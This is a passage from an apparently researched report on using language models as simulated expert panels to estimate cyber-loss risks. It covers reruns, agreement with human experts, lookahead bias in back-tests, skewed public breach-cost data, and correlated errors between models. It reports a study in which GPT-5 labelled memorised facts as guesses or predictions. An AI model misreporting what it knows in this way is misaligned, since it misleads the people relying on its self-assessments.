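For the manufacturer, suppose a panel run on one model estimates a loss event frequency of 0.05 a year and a panel run on another estimates 0.3. The sixfold gap is a better guide to the uncertainty than either panel's final range, and the analyst's interval should contain both figures. The analyst could infer less from close agreement, since both models could have made the same mistake.

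### Cheap reruns and written records

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study in about 11 minutes per model, at a cost of about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. A firm could run such a panel for every input in its risk register, the list of risks it tracks, but could not afford to do so with human experts. Murray's team argues that simulated experts would be useful even if they only matched human forecasters, because their speed and low cost would allow far more estimates.

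That argument depends on the errors varying from one estimate to the next. SaferAI filled in eight scenarios with the same model that gave lower quantities than the human experts in the one scenario that both estimated. Murray and colleagues accept that the totals may therefore all be too low.

A panel that is easy to rerun can also take in new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet measurements from after 2018 to the briefing and repeated the sea-level study on GPT-5.1. The medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 with strong warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new measurements covered only three to six years and differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres for each ice sheet, which was less than their margins of error. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that this 237-millimetre cut was the right response. The rerun showed that the panel reacts to evidence,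 but an ice-sheet expert would still have to judge whether the size of the reaction was sensible.

An analyst can also use reruns to find out what an estimate depends on, by removing one item from the briefing at a time, rewording the question or changing the model. Human experts would remember their earlier answers, and few would agree to answer many versions of the same question. Lorenz and Fritz also found the misread ransom figure by reading the models' reasoning traces, though the traces did not help with the number of attackers.

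### From agreement to accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human experts as supporting evidence, not proof. The experts' own estimates haven't been checked against the true probabilities either. In the malware study, the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, so at least one group must have been wrong by 8.3 points or more on average, whatever the true probabilities were. GPT-5.1 could therefore have matched group A almost perfectly and still have been badly wrong.

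If a simulated panel is within 5 points of human experts who are themselves 20 points from the truth, the panel's error is between 15 and 25 points. A firm can therefore judge a model's accuracy from its closeness to experts only to the extent that it knows how accurate the experts are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls the correlation between simulated and human estimates promising, but lists calibration against known outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. It also notes that disagreement between human groups makes even the human baseline uncertain.

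Individual experts in these studies also made mistakes. In the ransomware study, one gave a figure that was a third of the baseline in the briefing, apparently without noticing the baseline. In the malware study, one put the probability for the easiest problem at 75% and cut it to 30% after the discussion. Experts should have given wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

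Agreement between the panels may not be independent confirmation, either, because the models learned from public threat reports and security research that the human experts presumably also read. If a widely cited report exaggerated how often firms pay ransoms, both panels could repeat the exaggeration and appear to support each other.

Disagreement between simulated and human panels is easier to use than agreement. Lorenz and Fritz found an ambiguity in the wording of the ransom question because the models' estimates differed from the human panel's. A firm could have two or three people estimate a small sample of its inputs, compare their estimates with those of the simulated panels, and spend its remaining expert time on the inputs with the largest gaps. This approach would still miss any error that the people and the models share.

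Researchers can sometimes check experts' predictions against real outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the results of a randomized trial by the organization Active Site, which tested novices on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The forecasters gave numerical predictions before they learned the results, and could then update their views. If researchers asked a simulated panel the same questions before the results of such a trial were released, they could measure the panel's errors and the experts' errors against the same outcome.

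## Back-tests and contaminated training data

A firm can back-test a model without waiting for new outcomes by asking it to forecast past events and comparing its forecasts with the results. But the model's training data may include reports of those events. A forecast that uses information published after its supposed date has lookahead bias, which makes the model look more skilful than it is.

Training data can also distort a model's estimates outside back-tests. If much of the training data on cyber losses came from unreliable averages, the model's estimates for the manufacturer could be wrong in the same way. A firm can avoid lookahead bias by testing only on events that cannot be in the training data, but this does not remove errors from unreliable averages, which also affect estimates of future losses. If a back-test takes its answers from the same unreliable reports, a model that repeats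 their figures will score well.

### Back-testing on a famous breach

The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, which had to cancel 19,000 appointments. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) repeats the official cost estimate of £92 million.

Suppose a firm describes the first day of the WannaCry attack to a model and asks what the attack will eventually cost. A model that recalled the published figure would answer £92 million. A model that had never read about WannaCry might estimate £20 million, which is too low by a factor of 4.6. One that had learned only that the attack was unusually expensive might estimate £43 million, which is too low by a factor of 2.1.

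*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses a simple model to show that even partial memory like this greatly improves a test score. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way toward the true outcome, the squared error is multiplied by (1 − w)². Moving halfway removes 75% of the squared error, and moving 30% of the way removes 51%. Zhang and Stadie derived this for probability forecasts, but the arithmetic also works for the logarithm of a cost. On that scale, £43 million is halfway between £20 million and £92 million, so its squared error is a quarter of that of the forecast made without the leak.

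The manufacturer would get no such benefit, because nobody has written about its next attack. If the model's estimates are 4.6 times too low without that benefit, it would estimate $2 million for a typical loss that is actually $9.2 million.

In Zhang and Stadie's model, leakage is greatest for outcomes that surprised forecasters and that the training data covered heavily. A firm is likely to choose such cases for a back-test, because published costs exist mainly for large, well-documented breaches. Mixing in obscure cases helps only partly. The earlier 20-question test would reject a language model with 63% coverage about 81% of the time, but only about 12% of the time if the model had learned ten of the answers and its ranges always included them.

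### Measuring what a model remembers

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured a model's memory by withholding any information it could reason from. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They define lookahead propensity as the sum of the probabilities the model assigned to "up" and "down". It is close to 1 when the model answers "up" or "down" and close to 0 when it answers "unknown".

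Kodak's shares rose about 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. The model put the probability of a rise at about 0.9999 when given only the name, ticker and date.

A model can commit to a direction without remembering it correctly, so Gao and colleagues checked the recalled direction against actual returns. It predicted returns in the half of cases with the highest propensity but had no detectable relationship with them in the other half. The relationship was weak, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the recalled direction corresponding to a next-day return 0.127 percentage points higher, about 3% of the standard deviation of returns. Many of the confident answers were therefore probably guesses.

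The researchers then tested whether memory affected forecasts that had a proper basis. They gave the model 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 and asked whether each was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the stock. After adjusting for company and date, they estimated:

next-day return = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × propensity + b₃ × (forecast × propensity)

The estimate of b₃ was positive, so forecasts predicted returns better when the model also committed to an answer from memory. A one-step improvement in the forecast went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher at a propensity of 0 and 0.30 points higher at a propensity of 1. Raising the propensity by one standard deviation strengthened the forecast's effect by about 32% of its average size. In a second application, which predicted companies' capital spending from their earnings calls, the increase was about 12% and only just statistically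 significant.

After the knowledge cutoff, the propensity fell sharply, staying below 0.0001 in all 7,806 requests about dates in 2024. The forecasts still had some skill. A one-step improvement was associated with a return 0.44 points higher, up from an average of 0.21 before the cutoff, although market conditions may explain the increase. The capital-spending forecasts remained useful, but their effect fell from 0.55 to 0.23 points.

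Gao and colleagues find that b₃ is no longer significant after the cutoff, and they take this as confirmation that memory caused the earlier result. This is weaker evidence than the collapse in propensity, because once propensity hardly varies, any effect it has is hard to detect. The significant b₃ before the cutoff also has another possible explanation. Average propensity for stock news peaked in 2020, when markets were volatile, and headlines may move share prices more at such times whether or not a model remembers them.

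### Telling a model to ignore the outcome

A simpler approach is to ask the model what it knows, or to tell it to answer as if the date were earlier. Neither method worked when Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, including inflation rates and share prices. Each question offered three or four answers. On the facts used to measure knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76% right, compared with about 27% expected from guessing.

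In a second version, the model also stated with each answer whether it knew the value or was guessing. GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of the facts, and it answered 61% of the others correctly. For example, it picked Intel's exact closing price for January 2021, $55.51, and labelled it a guess. A firm that dropped from its back-test every case the model claimed to know would therefore keep many that the model had learned.

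Telling GPT-5 to "Assume that today is" an earlier date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The model still gave answers it had learned, but now called them predictions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) also tested such instructions, using nine models and 470 forecasting questions that had already been resolved. According to *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), it found that the instruction left a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance.

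Qian and colleagues also tested the Llama model that Gao and colleagues had used. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing on facts from after mid-2021, but it kept giving committed answers on facts up to early 2023. The two studies tested different facts, but the result is another reason not to equate a committed answer with an accurate memory.

Web access adds a second way for outcomes to leak. Researchers often restrict a model's searches to pages published before the forecast date, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that on both Google and DuckDuckGo, about a third of the pages returned by such searches contained information from after that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to January to September 2024 that returned a page mentioning a Nobel Prize announced that October.

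### Limits of the tests

Membership inference methods estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, typically from how well the model predicts it. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested five of these methods on seven fairly small models and 50 large US companies to determine which models had a given date in their training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

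The raw scores reached 0.99, but some models give higher values than others to every text, whether or not they trained on it. When the researchers compared each model only with itself, the scores fell to between 0.487 and 0.537. The first version of their paper reported that filtering out supposedly memorized forecasts improved trading results by 49%. They withdrew that claim after finding errors, including that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own. In the corrected test, dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter based on memorization.

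Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. Some of the models had trained only on text from before a fixed date, so they could not have read most of the answers. They still scored up to 0.64, apparently because they had learned general patterns about dates and eras. Six of seven ordinary models scored significantly higher than a comparison model that had no access to the outcomes, so they seemed to remember which years had strong growth. However, any resulting gain in growth forecasts was only a few percent, and with 50 quarters of data, the smallest gain the test could reliably detect was about 9% to 13%. A firm with a few dozen breaches would have even less chance of measuring how memory affects its results.

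A model's accuracy can fall on later questions without any leakage, so comparing its accuracy before and after its training cutoff cannot by itself establish contamination. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized any answers. Four of them still did better on the older questions, a pattern many researchers would have read as a sign of leakage. Accuracy fell because models have more information about the period near their cutoff, and that information becomes outdated.

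Zhang and Stadie propose two better comparisons. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because a model's knowledge should go out of date gradually, while memorized outcomes stop abruptly. The other takes the model's change in accuracy and subtracts the change for a similar model that could not have seen any of the outcomes. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the simple comparison would have flagged, though they could have missed small effects. Roy and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained only on earlier text predicted stock returns about as well as a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that lookahead bias was modest there. These results mostly concern routine economic and political questions, and a back-test on famous breaches is more exposed to leakage.

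### Two checks worth copying

Lorenz and Fritz used simulated panels to predict missing scores on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and checked in two ways whether the models had memorized the answers. First, they asked each model for a system's score without showing it any other scores or descriptions. GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 points in the full procedure. GPT-5.1's recall was barely better than guessing the average score, which gave an error of 20.0 points.

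This check would catch a model that had memorized the answers, but it could miss a vague memory that becomes useful only alongside other information. Lorenz and Fritz's second check covers that case by repeating the analysis using only systems whose results were published after each model's knowledge cutoff. The errors rose only to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for Opus 4.1, and the increases could be due to chance. The subsets contained just 11 and 8 systems, so the check rules out a large effect of memory but not a modest one.

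A firm could do the same with breaches. It would first give the model only the victim's name and the date, ask for the cost, and drop any case where the answer is close to the published figure. It would then check whether accuracy holds up on breaches whose costs became public after the model's training cutoff. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) notes that firms sometimes discover breaches years later, so an old attack can be a fair test if its cost was published after the cutoff. A recent attack is not a fair test if its cost estimate was in the training data.

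### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The safest test uses events that have not happened when the model makes its forecast. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probabilities for such events and scores them later. Epoch AI points out that this removes the risk of training contamination. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection concerns the comparison with people, not leaked answers. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

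*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. Models with web access did only slightly better than those without it, by 0.023 on a measure of squared error. This is good evidence that models can make real forecasts, but football matches are frequent and end within hours, while a ransomware loss at one manufacturer might not occur for twenty years.

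An insurer could run a closer test with its open claims. When a policyholder reports an attack, the insurer would record the model's range for the final cost, then compare it with the amount it eventually pays. The final cost could not be in the model's training data because it would not exist yet, and a large insurer would collect enough cases to measure how often the ranges contain the actual cost. However, the test would provide little evidence about loss event frequency, because every claim starts with an attack that has already happened.

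### What the public record of losses contains

Even a model that passes all these tests has learned about cyber losses from poor data. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cyber Risk* that most incident databases exist to help engineers improve security, so they describe technical weaknesses and rarely the economic consequences. One study that Woods and colleagues reviewed covered more than 12,000 incidents but used only 265 observations to analyze how cost varies with a firm's revenue and industry.

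The costs that become public come disproportionately from large firms, which are more likely to report losses. Suppose that 95 of 100 incidents cost $0.2 million each and five cost $20 million each, for an average of $1.19 million. If the press reports four of the large incidents but only five of the small ones, the average reported cost is $9 million, more than seven times too high. A model trained on the press coverage could repeat that error even if it reproduced every reported cost accurately.

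Published figures for a single incident also vary widely with whom they cover and whether they are means or medians. The figures below come from Woods and colleagues' review and three other sources. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) summarizes the study of more than 12,000 incidents, *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* gives medians from insurance claims published in 2019, and *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* quotes IBM's annual report on data breaches.

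| Data | Mean cost per incident | Median cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from small and medium-sized businesses | | $48,000 |
| Claims from large organizations | | $1.0 million |
| More than 12,000 cyber incidents | $6 million | $170,000 |
| IBM's 2023 report | $4.45 million | |
| Three operational-loss databases | $41 million to $66 million | $1.5 million to $4.7 million |

An analyst who used IBM's average as the typical loss for a small business would enter a number about 90 times the median claim. Both figures may be accurate for the firms they describe. In a review of the claims data, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends using medians instead of means.

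Surveys also have problems. Woods and colleagues point out that the annual breach survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, covers only companies that have detected a breach. They also warn that a few very large answers can dominate surveys of cyber-crime costs, and that the security vendors who publish many threat reports have reasons to exaggerate the danger.

Ponemon's report also gives an average cost per stolen record, but this figure is hard to scale to other firms. Suppose every breach costs $200,000 for investigators and lawyers plus $1 per record. A breach of 10,000 records then costs $210,000, or $21 per record, while one of 10 million costs $10.2 million, or about $1 per record. Applying the small breach's rate to the large one gives $210 million, about 20 times too much. The measure also doesn't capture the manufacturer's main risk, a production stoppage, which can cost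 millions even if no records are stolen.

### Do models repeat these figures?

There is direct evidence that models can reproduce published numbers, as GPT-5 did with the Intel share price it labelled a guess, and that they build on loss figures in a request, as Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts did with the ransom worksheet. None of the studies discussed here measured whether models rely on published breach averages learned in training. The claim that they do is an inference from these two findings and from how often the averages appear in print.

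A firm could test whether a model is estimating breach costs or repeating an average by asking for the typical cost of a breach at a shop with 20 employees, a manufacturer with 500 and a bank with 50,000. Each request would be made in a new session and contain no cost figures. If all three answers were close to $4.45 million, the model would probably be repeating an average. If they varied sensibly with size, the firm could be less worried, though all three estimates could still be too high.

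People reuse old figures. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) takes its costs for small and medium-sized incidents from the 2019 claims study by way of CISA's 2020 review. For the most serious incidents it uses WannaCry, because the review had no comparable estimate for healthcare. A future model may be trained on this paper, in which one attack represents a whole class of losses.

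An unreliable figure can also stay in circulation after its source is withdrawn. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, linked about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. That September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the exact figure, 80.83%, and described it as based on "comprehensive, real-world data". Security researchers then criticized the working paper for lacking evidence. MIT withdrew it (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*) and announced a revised version (Techzine, *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*). A model could still learn the claim from articles that repeated it, although it could also learn about the withdrawal.

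These reports contain no evidence that a language model produced the 80.83% figure. This case therefore does not document a loop in which models generate loss figures, publications print them and later models learn them, but such a loop is plausible and could form unnoticed. If staff used a model to estimate their company's breach costs for a survey, the survey average would partly reflect the model's guesses, and readers would mistake it for independent data.

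### Human analysts read the same reports

Human analysts largely rely on the same thin record. Human researchers wrote the paper that quotes IBM's averages, and Lopez and colleagues say that the lack of reliable data often makes expert judgment a crucial part of measuring cyber risk. Human experts have also heard of WannaCry, so a back-test on it would overstate their accuracy too. It would be unfair to reject a model for having read the reports that an analyst would have consulted anyway.

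The two differ in how easily someone can trace and correct an error. An analyst who uses $4.45 million can usually say where it came from, and a colleague can check whether the survey covered similar firms. A model asked for a loss range may combine many sources without naming any, and a reference it adds afterwards may not be the basis for the estimate. When a study is withdrawn, the analyst can stop using it. A firm can tell a model to disregard the study, but Qian and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the instruction to remove what the model has learned.

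A firm can reduce this difference by giving the model the original claims study, asking for the median loss among firms of a similar size, and having someone check the answer against the document. The model then extracts a figure from a visible source instead of supplying a typical loss on its own. For the manufacturer's ransomware loss, however, there may be no such study.

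## Whether different models make the same errors

A firm without a suitable claims study might ask two or three models for the same loss estimate and take agreement as confirmation. That only works if the models err in different ways. Researchers have measured how often models err together on exam questions, forecasts and share recommendations, and have found a great deal of shared error. Some of this overlap comes from how they measured it, and people share errors too.

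### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards that rank models by their answers to multiple-choice exam questions. One leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

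On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Almost every pair exceeded the random rate.

Models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on the second. Sharing a base architecture, the underlying design of the model, raised agreement by 7.6 points on the first. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and architectures, so a firm that consults the two best models may get similar errors from both. Accurate models may agree more partly because the questions they still miss have an unusually tempting wrong option.

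A majority vote helps less when models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, though this comparison is a little unfair to voting because a firm would not know in advance which model was best.

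### Copies of one model and models from different families

The correlation of about 0.7 between copies of one model, cited earlier, comes from Begin and colleagues' study of simulated prediction markets. In the study, copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not improve the market's accuracy, which stayed between 66% and 70%. A single copy scored 70%.

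They also compared models from four families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM. The correlation between families was 0.40, so ten models with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Assigning the Llama copies different roles, such as a skeptic or a domain expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. In Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels, by contrast, varying the personas barely changed the estimates.

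Part of the similarity comes from preference optimization, a training step that steers a model toward the kinds of answer people prefer. In published versions of the Tulu 3 models, the correlation between copies of the same model rose from 0.56 before this step to 0.80 after it for the smaller model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. The experiment did not compare different companies' models, so it does not show that the step also makes them more alike.

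Begin and colleagues describe the copies as forecasters, but the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions rather than predictions of future events. Many models probably learned these misconceptions from the same kinds of text, so the correlations could be lower on questions that do not invite a common mistake.

### Testing a correlation of 0.77

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of three models on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that were resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability of "yes", and the error was this probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The average was almost the same after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers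 the models had probably learned in training.

Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise". At a correlation of 0.77, three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But the correlation would be high even between forecasters who have nothing in common, because the errors are calculated by subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts.

Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the questions, and each gives a probability of 0.5 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the noise adds 0.2², or 0.04, so each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.29. The forecasters share only the variance from the outcomes, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86.

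The models did better than that, so a fairer test uses forecasters with some skill. In the table, the forecasters still have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, but their average forecast is higher for events that happen than for events that don't. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Average forecast when the event happens | Average forecast when it does not | Brier score | Correlation between errors |
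|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The three models' Brier scores were 0.16 to 0.18. The forecasters in the second row are about as accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75 even though their noise is independent. The models' correlation of 0.77 is therefore close to what independent noise alone would produce. The models may still share errors, but this correlation is not enough to show that they do.

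Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared errors. The correlation does not capture this bias, because adding the same amount to every forecast leaves a correlation unchanged. If a model added seven points to the manufacturer's 5% chance of an attack, the estimate would be 12%, and a second model with the same bias would appear to confirm it. Spiro's questions covered many subjects, so the bias could differ for rare losses.

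For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations on 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three models made a recommendation on the same stock in calm markets, all three recommendations were "buy" about 97% of the time. Zhang reports an error correlation of 0.96, but models that give the same recommendation on the same stock are judged against the same outcome and must be right or wrong together, so the figure mostly reflects how often they agreed.

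The agreement rate is probably too high as well, because the analysis excluded "hold" recommendations. Overall, 27% of DeepSeek's recommendations were to sell, and most of these must have come when at least one other model recommended neither buying nor selling. An analyst who counts only models that give a definite answer can overstate their agreement in the same way.

### Choosing a baseline

To judge whether models agree too much, we need to know how often they would agree if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues assumed that independent models would pick among the wrong options at random. But examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so independent models might well choose the same one more often than random picking would predict.

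Differences in question difficulty can also make independent estimators fail together. Suppose each estimator has a 10% chance of error on the easy half of a test's questions and a 70% chance on the hard half, so it is wrong 40% of the time overall. If every question were equally hard, three independent estimators would all be wrong on 6.4% of them (0.4³). Here they would all be wrong on 17.2%, or 2.7 times as often, because their errors are concentrated on the hard questions.

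Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed data from the two leaderboards using a baseline that also accounted for question difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers. With this baseline, the correlations between models shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

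This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method uses the models' own answers to judge which questions are hard. If the same false belief leads every model to miss a question, the method labels that question hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed uncorrelated. Correlations appeared as they added other companies' models and it became clear that some of the supposedly hard questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any set of answers look independent.

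Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance which kinds of agreement count as expected, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences between the results. On the first leaderboard, a more flexible baseline sorted the models into clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them rather than what they were good at. They conclude that some of the shared error on that leaderboard is real. The second leaderboard had too little variety for them to tell whether its shared error was real.

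For an insurer that averages many firms' loss estimates, the direction of the errors matters most. Models get hard exam questions wrong together, but when a loss is hard to estimate, some models could be far too high and others far too low, and those errors would partly cancel. A researcher could test whether models underestimate the same losses by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each estimate to the actual loss, then correlating these errors between models. None of these studies did this for business losses.

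### What people share

The other natural baseline is the correlation between human forecasters. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in a crowd, but takes that range from earlier research instead of calculating it for Metaculus forecasters. A fair comparison would give individual people and models the same questions on the same date with the same background information. It would use one formula for both and compare people and models of similar accuracy, because accuracy affects the correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the effect of the shared outcome.

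The questions would also have to be new. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that human forecasts may be in a model's training data or search results. If several models repeated the same published forecast, they would look correlated with one another and with people for that reason alone.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often people make the same errors, though not on the questions that Spiro used. It analyzed 6,608 people who answered 497 questions in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as three independent forecasters with the same accuracy would be. The example with easy and hard questions gives the same ratio, so people can fail together this often without influencing one another.

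The study then adjusted for question difficulty and forecaster accuracy. People with the same randomly assigned training were no more likely to be wrong together than people with different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, but the result suggests that sharing information makes errors more alike and that sharing a method doesn't necessarily do so.

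Better-informed people may also have more information in common. In *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a statistical analysis of forecasters from the same project, the best-informed forecasters necessarily shared much of their information with others. Some of the extra similarity between accurate models could likewise be a side effect of knowing more.

### Looking for the models' errors in human forecasts

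If people adopt the models' errors, even human estimates will become less independent. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's forecast before that month with its forecast from February 2023 onward to test whether it had moved toward the language models' average forecast.

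The community forecast had moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts also tend to move toward the true outcome as news arrives, and a model that is right more often than not will tend to point in the same direction. After Spiro adjusted for this, a model forecast 10 percentage points above the community's earlier one was associated with a rise of only 0.2 points in the community forecast, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

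The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it was real. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.7. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would detect the effect reliably, but by the study's own method 500 would give only about a 46% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would take roughly 1,300. The test also used forecasts from just two months after the launch, when few forecasters had had time to form habits, and its model forecasts came from later models than the ones people could have consulted.

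Spiro's last test compared the models' and the community's errors by subject. Before ChatGPT's release, the community tended to overestimate the probability of "yes" most on the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models inherited people's existing biases from their training data. With only five subjects, and just six questions on one of them in the later period, the change could easily be due to chance.

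Metaculus forecasters are also not representative of risk analysts. They were much more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.08, and had good reason to trust their own judgment, whereas an analyst estimating a rare loss may not.

### Many firms using one model

No published study appears to compare the risk figures of many firms that use the same model. The closest substitute is a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models scored 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions. Each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have gotten none.

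Random ranking is again a weak baseline, because employers who judged perfectly would also agree on the least suitable applicants. Kim and colleagues also measured the models' scoring errors against human ratings of some of the résumés. The errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of about 0.65. As in Spiro's study, part of this correlation comes from subtracting the same number from both models' scores, here a human rating that may have been wrong.

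Firms' loss estimates could be more or less correlated than the answers that copies of a model give to the same question. Each manufacturer would give the model different information about its own backups and factories, which could lower the correlation. But firms that use the same risk software might also send the model the same instructions and industry figures, which could raise it.

An insurer could measure a model's average error by having it estimate the cost of attacks on many policyholders, using only facts known before each attack, and comparing the estimates with the actual costs. If the estimates were 40% too low on average, adding more policyholders would not remove that error. The insurer could then run the same test on a second model and on the policyholders' own estimates to see whether their average errors were smaller or in the opposite direction.

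### Supervisors' concern, and what firms already share

Financial supervisors worry about uniform models even without this evidence. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the EU's European Systemic Risk Board, rank "model uniformity" third in importance among the features of AI that can worsen financial crises. They argue that if many firms use similar models, those firms can end up with similar exposures and react to shocks in the same way. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead firms to misprice and misallocate credit.

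The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (April 2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on "herding" that could amplify selloffs. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, wants supervisors to watch for reliance on common data or pre-trained models, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

Much of this concern is about trading and lending, where firms that act alike can move prices. Loss estimates affect the financial system more slowly, through capital, insurance prices and reinsurance. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) cites some evidence that suppliers are becoming more concentrated, with the top three providing 44% of the third-party AI models used by UK financial firms, up from 18% in 2022. These figures cover AI models for any purpose, so they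 do not show how many firms use the same model to estimate losses.

Firms' estimates were not fully independent even before language models. Many firms share loss data, breach reports and catastrophe models, hire the same consultants, and buy libraries of ready-made scenarios. A language model may therefore repeat an error that was already common. The Good Judgment results support this, since people who shared information also shared errors.

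But when firms share a loss database, local staff still adjust the industry figure for their own firm. The banks that worked with Yao and colleagues reached very different estimates even with the same structured method, partly because of how each bank's experts saw their own controls. If the same model replaced those experts, it could remove some of that variation, including the part that reflected real differences between banks. A shared model could also supply both the industry figure and the adjustment for each firm. How much this would add to the errors firms already share is unknown.

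### Whether asking several models helps

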